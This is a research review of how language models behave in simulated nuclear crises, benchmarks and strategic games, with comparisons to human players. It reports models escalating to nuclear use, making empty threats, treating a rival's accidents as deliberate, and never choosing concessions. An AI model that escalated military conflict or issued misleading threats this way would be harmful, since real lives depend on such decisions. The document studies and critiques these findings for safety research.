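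The side that chooses the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. If neither side reaches that lead, the side with more territory at the end wins. Any action at the nuclear level, even an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moves it one to three rungs higher. Only the side that has the accident learns that it was unintended.

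The table shows the percentage of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level:

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or a higher one. Payne's figure somewhat overstates how often models used nuclear weapons, because two of the higher levels are only threats against cities. Three times, a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

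A game also contains many choices. The LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or anything more severe in at most 11% of its actions. It also objects that the totals include accidents, which can only escalate an action. GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war. In both of its games that were counted as reaching strategic war, it had chosen a less severe action, and an accident escalated it. Gemini chose strategic war once.

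### Did the threats work?

The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). On the next turn, the rival moved down the escalation ladder in 77 cases (27%) and stayed where it was or moved up in the other 208. Rivals moved down after nuclear actions at a similar rate, 25%. For tactical nuclear use and above, Payne reports that rivals moved down 18% of the time in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance, which favors the spiral model.

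The figures don't establish this, because they combine rivals that escalated with rivals that stayed at the same level. Deterrence aims to prevent further escalation, so a threat may well have worked on a rival that stayed at the same level. The figures also need to be compared with how often rivals de-escalated when there was no threat. If they did so after only 15% of those turns, the 27% rate after threats would mean that threats restrained them, whereas a baseline of 40% would mean that threats made them less likely to de-escalate. Payne doesn't report this baseline or give separate figures for rivals that escalated and rivals that stayed at the same level.

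GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out. In one game it promised "appropriate measures" if Claude used nuclear weapons, when Claude was already using them. The overall success rate therefore mostly reflects weak threats. But Claude's 34 threats succeeded only slightly more often, 29% of the time, although Claude was much more likely to act on them. This counts against deterrence theory, which predicts that credible threats work better than empty ones.

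The timing of the game also weakens threats, because a player cannot see its opponent's announcement before choosing its own action. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger actions than it took. On turn 19 it announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and this time chose one, which an accident turned into strategic war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, and the warning came too late to deter it.

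Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped conflict up instead of preventing it. This rests on the three games in which models played themselves:

| Both sides played by | Credibility | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two copies of Claude escalated quickly, but the two copies of GPT-5.2, which were also highly credible, never went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The copies of Gemini had little credibility and took a nuclear step sooner than either pair. Claude and GPT-5.2 also played different scenarios, so the difference between them may have had nothing to do with credibility. Calling Claude highly credible is also only loosely accurate. Across all its games, it kept to its announcements 84% of the time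 at low levels of escalation but exceeded them in 60% to 70% of its actions at higher levels.

What rivals expect a player to do seems to matter more. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's rivals believed that it would hold back, and they took advantage of this. It had 57% of the nuclear power in those games but lost all four that it played against other models. If models pay more attention to a rival's actions than to its arsenal, they may not react much to a growing stockpile either. But Claude once gave its superior arsenal as a reason for escalating, so more weapons might embolden their owner even if they don't deter a rival.

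The accidents could provide a much better test of the spiral model, because they raise one side's action at random and the rival can't tell. Researchers could compare the rival's next move after an accident with its next move after a turn that carried the same risk but had no accident. If rivals escalate more after accidents, escalation provokes them, and if they escalate less, it restrains them. Payne's published data contain 46 turns with accidents.

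So far, Payne has examined only what the models wrote about accidents. Two of their habits would contribute to a spiral of escalation. The models treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate, and none ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so.

### Why did nobody back down?

No model in any game chose any of the ladder's eight forms of concession and withdrawal, which range from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The most accommodating action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Payne reports in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that losing models either escalated or were defeated while trying to.

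The rules gave the models little reason to do anything else. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so no settlement can benefit both, and a concession only gives up territory. The scenario texts also discourage restraint. In one, the models read that weakness would set off "a cascade of defections" among allies. In another, they read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Every game also begins in a crisis that deterrence has failed to prevent, with one side pressing for advantage.

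Still, the rules can't fully explain why the models made no concessions. GPT-5.2 often held back while it was losing territory, so it was not simply trying to win. It showed restraint by doing less harm, but like the other models, it never made even the smallest concession.

### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though many ended sooner. The ranking of the models reversed. These are the shares of games that each model won against the other two:

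| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% (6 of 6) | 33% (2 of 6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% (1 of 4) | 38% (3 of 8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% (0 of 4) | 75% (6 of 8) |

GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that it was behind and that there was "no future turn to recover". It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. A known ending has a similar effect in the simpler games.

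The samples are small, however. If deadlines made no difference, randomly reshuffling Claude's 12 results would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's results. Six of the games were also between these two models, so the two sets of results overlap.

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Two of these scenarios describe threats to national survival, and one adds that "all options must be considered". This wording could have led to nuclear use even without a deadline. The mineral contest is a fairer test because its text never mentions nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its mineral games with a deadline, and won both. Payne also quotes from a mineral game it played against Gemini without an enforced deadline. On turn 40, GPT-5.2 was still trying to avoid "a spiral into actual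 nuclear employment", and it lost. This suggests that the deadline itself led to nuclear use, but the comparison includes only one game without an enforced deadline.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that treating such games as wargames is a category error, because the games provide data about language models and not about the people who would manage a real crisis. Their objection applies to predictions about human crises, but not to conclusions about how models behave against each other. The evidence for those conclusions is limited mainly by the number of games and by their rules.

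### Asking about weapons directly

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark includes questions about acquiring and limiting weapons, which Payne's crises leave out. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, built it with the AI company Scale AI. Two international relations specialists wrote its 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state decides how far to escalate. The other 75 are divided equally among scenarios about seeking nuclear weapons, stopping another state's weapons program, and cooperating with agreements to limit weapons or their spread.

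By changing the country that receives the advice and adding sentences to some scenarios, Jensen and colleagues produced 9,514 questions. They asked eight models each question five times, with the answers in a random order. All the figures in this table are percentages, and only the arms control column comes from outside the escalation questions:

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Rejects arms control | Same answer all five times |
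|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 10 | 0 | 54 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 | 20 | 0.8 | 53 | 25 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55 | 8 | 0.7 | 41 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 11 | 1.9 | 69 | 72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32 | 22 | 1.0 | 72 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 | 15 | under 0.1 | 44 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 9 | 0.7 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45 | 15 | 0.9 | 52 | 37 |

Restraint in a crisis is a poor guide to a model's views on arms control. Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model, but it was the second most likely to reject arms control. GPT-5.2 made nuclear threats more often than Gemini but was much more willing to limit weapons. Experimenters therefore can't rely on a measure of escalation to tell them whether models will build up arms. All the models almost always advised against seeking nuclear weapons. When another state had a weapons program, each model usually recommended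 a limited intervention, such as sabotage. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

The answers also varied widely with the country being advised. On average, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but only 10% when advising the United States. Among the nuclear-armed states, rejections of arms control ranged from 59% for Britain to 82% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences need not be bias, since real states have different doctrines. In a sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The same model might therefore arm more or less in a simulation with real countries than in one with invented countries.

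GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and comparing its results shows what these questions leave out. It chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers to the benchmark. At that rate per turn, it would use nuclear weapons in fewer than one in 400 games of 22 turns, but in Payne's crises it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 9 of 14 games. Alarming language can account for some of the gap. When Jensen and colleagues added one sentence about a threat to the nation's survival and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use rose from 12.8% to 17.0%. The rest may come from Payne's rules and deadlines, or from the interaction itself, since a threat can draw a counter-threat that leaves both sides in a more dangerous position.

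Chance can also have larger effects in a game than in a questionnaire, because a single nuclear threat changes the rest of the crisis. When GPT-5.2 answered each escalation question five times, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options on 21% of the questions. Payne played most combinations of models and scenarios only once, so a second tournament might have different winners.

Neither study can show whether threats make models less willing to limit their weapons. An experimenter could test this by combining the two methods, pausing a crisis to ask each side whether it would accept limits on its arsenal, once before its rival makes a threat and once after. The answers could then be compared with those from games without a threat.

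## Do models fight more than people placed in the same game?

Payne's crises had no human players, so they can't show whether people in the same position would have held back. Payne argues in *AI Arms and Influence* that such simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. A few studies have given people and models the same task. Models have seemed more aggressive than people in some wargames, but often less aggressive in very simple games.

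### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

The most detailed comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old. It had 214 national security experts (107 in the published version) play out a crisis between the United States and China in 48 teams. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group, and the teams advise the US president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation.

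In the first of two moves, a team chooses among seven orders about opening fire, including orders on whether a new AI weapon may pick targets or fire by itself. The president then uses the weapon whatever the team advised, and it kills Chinese fishermen. In the second move, the team can choose any number of responses, including diplomacy, a draft, cyber operations and an invasion. The two moves offer 21 possible actions in all.

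GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the game 80 times, separately from the experts. One copy of the model wrote a discussion among all six members of a team and then stated the team's decision. It was instructed to portray human behavior as accurately as possible. The experiment therefore tested how the models portray officials, which may differ from how the models would act if they were in charge.

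Both the experts and the models changed their choices when China's behavior became more threatening. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. With only 48 human teams, the lack of a statistically significant difference is a fairly loose standard for similarity.

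The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets for a human to shoot at. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. It did so more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

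In the second move, all three models chose to "surge domestic defense production" more often than the experts did, which is the result closest to an arms buildup. But the extra production cost nothing in the game. When the models wrote out a discussion first, they also chose more actions overall than the experts, so they may have chosen this one more often only because they chose more of everything.

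Lamparth and colleagues also classified every action as aggressive or de-escalatory and checked whether teams were consistent:

| Team | Aggressive in move 2 after an aggressive move 1 | Aggressive in move 2 after a de-escalatory move 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Restraint was more likely to last among the experts, although the margin of error on their 65% runs from 50% to 78%. The figures are high throughout partly because only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory in the second move, while defending, gathering intelligence and even preserving the status quo count as aggressive.

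The models were bad at representing differences between players. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices.

### Newer models and student teams

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six more recent models with groups of students at American universities. Three of their exercises were international crises, over Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic, and the fourth was a wildfire in the United States. Each group played a country or an organization. In every round, it chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six. The table shows how often each model made the same choice as the students:

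| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Blind guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the length of the list, so no model clearly beat guessing in round 2. Agreement fell partly because the wildfire exercise, where the models agreed with the students most, had only one round and so isn't in the second column. Each role seems to have had only one group of students, so we can't tell how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

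All six models chose more severe actions in round 2 than in round 1, and explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk. The increase was largest for Gemini and Claude and comparatively small for GPT-5.2. The students also escalated moderately. These results show that some current models escalate faster than students in a crisis, but they don't show that models in general fight more than people.

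### An older precedent

Lamparth and colleagues also say that an early attempt by the US military to replace human wargamers with computer models led to more nuclear use. Their source, Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), instead compares two games that were both played by people.

In the mid-1950s, two groups at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, each designed a "Cold War Game". In the mathematicians' version, players managed quantities such as crops and military forces under fixed rules. A table listed what a hydrogen bomb would destroy, such as half of a country's capital and 30% of its population. This game led to nuclear war several times. In one round, the superpowers began by bombing each other, and the player in charge of the Middle East then occupied both.

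In the social scientists' version, specialists and diplomats played the roles of governments under few fixed rules, while referees and a "nature" committee added unexpected events. The game was played four times, and no one used nuclear weapons. Players used them in only two of 26 later games of this kind, held at MIT between 1958 and 1972.

Emery argues that realism made players feel the weight of their decisions. But the two RAND games also had different players and rules, and Emery acknowledges that the mathematicians may have been deliberately pushing the boundaries. Whatever the explanation, the precedent concerns abstract games, not computers. It also conflicts with any simple rule that realistic games bring out aggression.

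### More cooperative than people, at least at first

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, models have often cooperated more than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* lists a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people in earlier studies. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 50 answers from each of five leading models of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro cooperated in 60% of its answers, GPT-4o in 94%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 in all of them. The cooperation rate for people was 45%.

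Some newer models may cooperate less than people when a prisoner's dilemma has no story. Several that Cobben and colleagues tested never reached mutual cooperation when they saw only the payoffs. If two people each cooperated 45% of the time, both would cooperate in about 20% of games. The comparison is rough because no people played Cobben and colleagues' games.

Models also tend to play closer to equilibrium than people do in a guessing game called the beauty contest. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do so, they all choose 0, which is the equilibrium. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, people guess about 37 on average, while leading models in a 2025 experiment guessed about 18.

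### Do models repeat textbook answers?

Po Han Teo, an independent researcher, proposes an explanation in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. People can't fully work out most games, so they use shortcuts that push their choices away from the theoretical answer. Teo writes this as

human choice = theoretical choice + δ

where δ is the systematic human deviation. The solutions to famous games appear in textbooks and papers, and a model trained on these can reproduce them without working anything out. Its δ should then be close to zero. In an unfamiliar game, a model would make errors of its own, but they should follow a different pattern from human ones. Teo suggests four ways to tell a human deviation from random noise or imitation:

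- It depends on features of the game, such as the stakes or whether the opponent is identifiable.
- It leans in the direction that a known bias predicts, such as a stronger dislike of losses than liking for gains.
- In repeated games, a person's choice depends on their previous choice, even after allowing for the state of the game.
- It stays about the same when experimenters reword the game, whereas a model's imitation of it should vary with the wording.

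The proposal implies that models in contests would spend what theory predicts, and so arm less than people, who overspend. This has not been tested. With two players and a prize of 100, a model that repeats the textbook solution should spend 25, whereas people typically spend 43. With nine players, it should spend less than a third as much as people.

However, the early results from the prisoner's dilemma fit the proposal poorly. The game is very famous and its textbook answer is to defect, yet GPT-3.5 strayed further from that answer than people did. Teo's framework allows for weaker models that fail to find the theoretical answer, and the newer models' behavior with bare payoffs fits better. A harder problem is that economics papers also report how much people overspend in contests. A model could therefore reproduce either the theoretical figure or the human one, and the proposal doesn't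 predict which.

### A fixed depth of reasoning

Teo's later *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* describes models as players who reason a fixed number of steps ahead. In the beauty contest, level-0 players guess without any strategy, for an average of 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two thirds of it, about 33. A level-2 player guesses 22, and higher levels guess closer to zero. Human guesses spread over several levels. Teo tested six sizes of one older model family, Qwen 2.5, and each size mostly guessed one or two numbers.

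The models also didn't adjust their play over a repeated game the way people do. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from contributions, but each player earns most by keeping everything. People start by giving about half and then give about 0.9 tokens less each round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Teo concludes that a model's level of reasoning depends on the type of game and then stays the same during play.

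Another of Teo's results makes this less certain. When told how much the others gave on average, the largest model gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token in that average, much like people who cooperate only if others do. Since the model can respond to others, a group of copies may keep contributing simply because none of them freeloads. Teo could test this by replacing one copy with a program that never contributes.

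The two explanations imply different patterns of arming. If models don't adjust to their rivals, they will arm at a steady rate, which produces a buildup without a race. If they merely had nothing to respond to, one aggressive newcomer could set off a race among models that had seemed peaceful. Teo notes that, unlike the Qwen models, larger models in Affonso's benchmark defected in the last round of a game with a known end, so the fixed-depth account may not apply to the best current models.

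Depth of reasoning should matter little in a two-player contest. If a level-0 player spends 50 on a prize of 100, the best reply is about 21, and the best reply to 21 is about 25, which is the equilibrium. One step of reasoning therefore lowers spending to well below the 43 that people spend. Like the textbook account, the fixed-depth account predicts that models will overspend less than people.

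### Why do the two kinds of game disagree?

Part of the disagreement comes from the games' different incentives. A player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma gives up a higher payoff, whereas a team in the Taiwan crisis game could add an aggressive action to its list without giving anything up. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also point out that wargames give human players a strong bias toward action. People may therefore be more aggressive in a wargame than in a real crisis, so a model that matches them is not necessarily cautious.

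The model's role differs too. In the prisoner's dilemma, it usually answers for itself, and developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable. In the Taiwan crisis, it wrote lines for generals and cabinet officials, who often act forcefully in the histories and novels that models learn from. This difference in role is a plausible but untested explanation for the difference in behavior. An experimenter could test it by running the crisis twice, once asking the model to predict what a team of officials would do and once asking it to decide for itself.

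Realism alone doesn't explain the pattern. Adding a story made several of Cobben and colleagues' models more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, just as realism seems to have restrained the players at RAND. And in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, models often attacked in a game with no story. A fair test would present the same payoffs to people and models both as bare numbers and as a military crisis. If the models' choices changed more than people's, the wording of the game would account for much of the disagreement.

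### Missing hawks and doves

The models that Xie and colleagues tested varied much less than people, as did the models in the AI development race. In the prisoner's dilemma, 55% of people defected, while three of the five models never defected.

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, found the same narrowness in arguments between a buyer and a seller over an online purchase. They gave the models personality profiles distributed like those of the human participants. An automatic classifier still rated the models as angrier on average than people, with less variation between conversations. Anger also predicted conflict poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed more than twice as much anger as people but almost never walked away from the negotiation, while Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away 53% of the time.

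An invented example shows why variety matters for arms races. Eight nations can each buy one unit of arms per turn for 14 turns. Hawks buy every time and doves never do:

| Group of eight | Average bought per nation | Usual gap between most and least armed | Groups in which nobody arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks and doves mixed at random, half of each overall | 7 | 14 | 0.4% |
| Eight copies of one player, equally likely to be a hawk or a dove | 7 | 0 | 50% |
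| Eight copies of a player who buys half the time at random | 7 | about 5 | Almost none |

The average is the same in all three cases. But if one hawk is enough to frighten the others into arming, as can happen in Baliga and Sjöström's model, almost every mixed group will have an arms race, while half the groups of copies will stay at peace. If the danger comes from one side gaining a large lead, as in the rocket game, mixed groups are again the most dangerous.

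The third row also shows that randomness is a poor way to reproduce a mix of hawks and doves. Teo found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, only widened the spread around a single typical choice. Combining models of different sizes and settings worked better. On one measure of spread, people scored 0.200, one configuration scored 0.109, and the combined group scored 0.179. But a similar spread doesn't guarantee similar types of player. An experimenter would still have to check whether the group includes some players who keep arming when everyone else has stopped and others who hold back when everyone else is arming.

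## What makes populations of models arm or hold back?

League and Dawson put language models in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations with an old border dispute. The nations staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, although League and Dawson had expected the escalation that Rivera and colleagues and Payne had reported. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance slightly in its favor, the nations again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In both cases, the players had set their own agendas. In a third, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned into a nuclear war.

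League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions, but they say they ran each case too few times to be sure. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The players began without assigned goals, and they wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. Either difference could explain the early restraint. League and Dawson's main point is that nobody has isolated the source of escalation. By their account, Payne attributes it to the models, while Panda and Reddie attribute it to the training text.

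The causes of arming may also differ from the causes of attack. In the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, removing the nations' goals made GPT-3.5 less violent but didn't stop the buildup. League and Dawson came closer to testing for an arms race by giving Red new weapons without changing the goals. This didn't lead to war, but they don't report whether Blue tried to acquire more weapons in response.

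### Training text that dwells on conflict

Panda and Reddie argue that models escalate because of what people have written about nuclear strategy. The classic works analyze threats and resolve, and few authors have explained how to end a nuclear war after limited use. Public statements add to the problem because officials overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make deterrence credible, while their private doubts rarely reach the public record.

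Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the simulation with Rivera, suspects the same cause but told Politico, "We don't really know why that is." Historians have written at great length about the Cuban Missile Crisis, so The Decoder, which reported her remark, chose a poor example when it cited the crisis as a peaceful outcome that the literature rarely covers in detail. But much of the writing on the crisis praises firmness under threat, so the lesson writers draw from a peaceful outcome may matter more than how much they write about it.

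Models sometimes repeat what they have read. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that follows history this closely would also arm whenever the historical country did.

However, training text can't easily explain why models differ so much. Developers train their models on much of the same public writing, yet Claude Sonnet never attacked in the baseline of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, while GPT-5 went to war in nearly every game. Training text alone also can't explain why the same model behaves differently when its goals change. Models may learn both aggressive and peaceful patterns from the text, and the situation may determine which one they follow.

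League and Dawson suggest asking whether models escalate more or less when prompted in Mandarin or Russian. They cite a finding in *Nature* that models give answers friendlier to a regime when prompted in the language of a country that tightly controls its press. A more direct test would be to further train some copies of a model on texts about deterrence and others on texts about disarmament, then compare how much they arm.

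### Does safety training restrain models?

Stanford HAI, a research institute, points out that GPT-4-Base, the most escalatory model in the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, was the only one without *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they prefer. This training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so GPT-4-Base may have escalated partly because it was bad at the task.

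Other comparisons suggest that safety training does less to restrain models. The Mistral-7B model that Elbaum and Panter tested had limited safety training, yet it escalated less than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Payne's paper proposes that human feedback can even produce escalation, which Panda and Reddie find reasonable. And every model in the 2024 simulation built up its forces, with or without safety training. Safety training may therefore discourage violence without discouraging models from buying weapons, which looks harmless in any single answer.

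A developer could find out how training affects whether models arm or hold back by running the same simulation with one model before and after each stage of its training. Comparing finished models from different companies can't settle this, because they differ in size, data and much else.

### Fifty words in the prompt

The best evidence that escalation isn't a fixed trait comes from changes that need no training at all. Elbaum and Panter kept the neutral scenario, with its roughly 1,800 words of instructions to each nation, and either lowered the temperature or added fewer than 50 words. They ran ten games with each version:

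| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Private note on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private note on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The model read a research summary explaining that adversaries may find offensive capabilities threatening, which is the core of the security dilemma, but this made little difference. Asking the model to write out a plan for reducing risk before it acted had a much larger effect. That 57% reduction is less impressive than it looks, because telling the model to think about de-escalation is close to asking for it.

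Lowering the temperature adds no instruction to the prompt and only makes the model stick more closely to its most probable answers, so Mistral's less probable answers must have been more hostile on average. Fewer nuclear actions can't explain the whole reduction, because they account for only about 5% of the baseline score. Each nation took an average of 0.08 per game, at 60 points each. Lowering the temperature won't calm every model, since it made the agents in *Artificial Leviathan* more violent.

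Even the calmer versions escalated as the game went on. On the last day, the score was 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the note on de-escalation, compared with 11.1 in the baseline. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, and they didn't measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their goals. If a short note can lower escalation this much, a user's careless wording could presumably raise it.

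Recent models may be less sensitive to pressure to escalate. Scale AI reports that adding sentences that pressed for a nuclear strike changed the rate of nuclear choices by at most about 8 percentage points, and that the change was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. Changing which country received the advice had a larger effect. However, the models answered single questions, and small changes in each answer could add up over a long game.

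In 2024, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for free-form advice in a military crisis and found that the same model often recommended quite different plans. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random variation between answers did. An experimenter who tests only one wording may therefore attribute restraint or aggression to some other cause when the phrasing produced it.

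### Menus and rewards

The list of actions a model can choose from can encourage arming by making it look normal, cheap or useful, as Rivera and colleagues' list did. It can also leave out the action the model would otherwise choose. Scale AI recommends checking for this, as Jensen and colleagues did with their questions about arms control.

Adding peaceful options doesn't always make models hold back. The models in Payne's simulated crises never chose any of the concessions on their list. The rules for winning are a more likely cause than the available actions. An experimenter could test this by keeping all 30 actions but changing the rules so that some settlements benefit both sides.

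The free-form moves in League and Dawson's games don't limit players to a list, but someone has to interpret them. If a player writes that it will "strengthen the border", a referee must decide whether that means fences, patrols or missiles. This gives the referee more power than in games with a fixed list, so differences between the two formats may partly reflect the referee's decisions.

### What the referee adds

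Rivera and colleagues used the same referee model in every game, so the referee can't explain why some models escalated more than others, but it could have pushed all of them in the same direction. For example, if a referee describes a routine purchase as a provocation and the rival responds, the response makes the description look correct.

Wargamers have argued about the referee's role for two centuries. Prussian officers in the 1820s resolved moves with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires used their own judgment because the rules were too slow. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much this choice matters when the referee is an AI. In nine games, players made 378 scripted moves and stated each move's odds of success. The referee turned these odds into a target, and a 20-sided die decided whether the move succeeded. Epstein then had the same referee rule on the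 same moves again with the same die rolls.

On a second run, 3% to 6% of the outcomes changed when the referee started from a rulebook number it could adjust, compared with 14% to 16% when it set the target on its own. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as referee changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than a repeat run did, a difference too small to confirm with nine games. For these two models, the referee's freedom mattered more than which model served as referee.

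Such changes could add up in a longer game. Suppose ten rulings are important enough to alter its course. If each has a 5% chance of coming out differently on a second run, at least one will do so in about 40% of games, and if the chance is 15%, in about 80%. Two runs with identical players could therefore end very differently because of the referee alone.

But inconsistent rulings don't necessarily push players toward war. A panel of four AI referees changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8 because 24 changes went in one direction and 16 in the other. Epstein's exercise was also about an AI security incident rather than a military crisis, and its scripted players couldn't react to rulings. To find out whether referees cause escalation, an experimenter could give the same list of events to several referees and to a program that only reports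 the facts, then let the players continue from each account.

### Copies and strangers

In self-play, a model plays copies of itself, so every side has the same leanings and a tendency that would be harmless in one player can reinforce itself. Self-play can also hide a danger that appears when different models play each other. In the games of Cobben and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated far less successfully with other models than with its own copy. Messages between players and the spread of successful agents can also change a population's behavior.

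Richardson's equations show how much the partner can matter. Suppose that a cautious model adds 0.5 units of arms a year for each unit its rival holds, and a reactive model adds 1.5. Give both a fatigue coefficient of 1 and a grievance term of 10 (all these numbers are invented):

| Pair | Product of the reaction coefficients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two cautious models | 0.25 | Both settle at 20 |
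| One cautious, one reactive | 0.75 | Cautious settles at 60, reactive at 100 |
| Two reactive models | 2.25 | Arms grow without limit |

The cautious model ends up with three times as many arms against the reactive model as against a copy of itself, although it reacts in the same way to both. The reactive model arms without limit against a copy of itself but levels off against the cautious model. If the reactive model's reaction coefficient were 2.5, the product of the two models' coefficients would be 1.25, and even the mixed pair would race without limit.

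Experimenters could therefore use each model's coefficients to predict how a mixed pair will behave, but averaging the results of two self-play games would not work. Even the coefficients would fail if a model's reactions depend on the opponent's apparent identity. *AI Arms and Influence* warns that how a crisis unfolds may depend on which systems the two sides deploy. Running the same model more often doesn't help because every copy has the same biases, as League and Dawson point out.

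### Can planners use these games anyway?

A language model that plays both nation and referee decides what a government attempts and also what happens as a result. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues AI is not ready for strategic conflicts, names five ways in which such games can fail. The examples in this table are invented:

| Failure mode | How it could arise in a simulated arms race |
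|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials who already want a larger army cite the game as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why the referee decided that a purchase alarmed a neighbor |
| Role collapse | Governments with different interests all begin to reason alike |
| Escalation-through-adjudication | The referee describes a defensive purchase as preparation for an attack |
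| Failure of strategic imagination | No player thinks of an unfamiliar kind of treaty |

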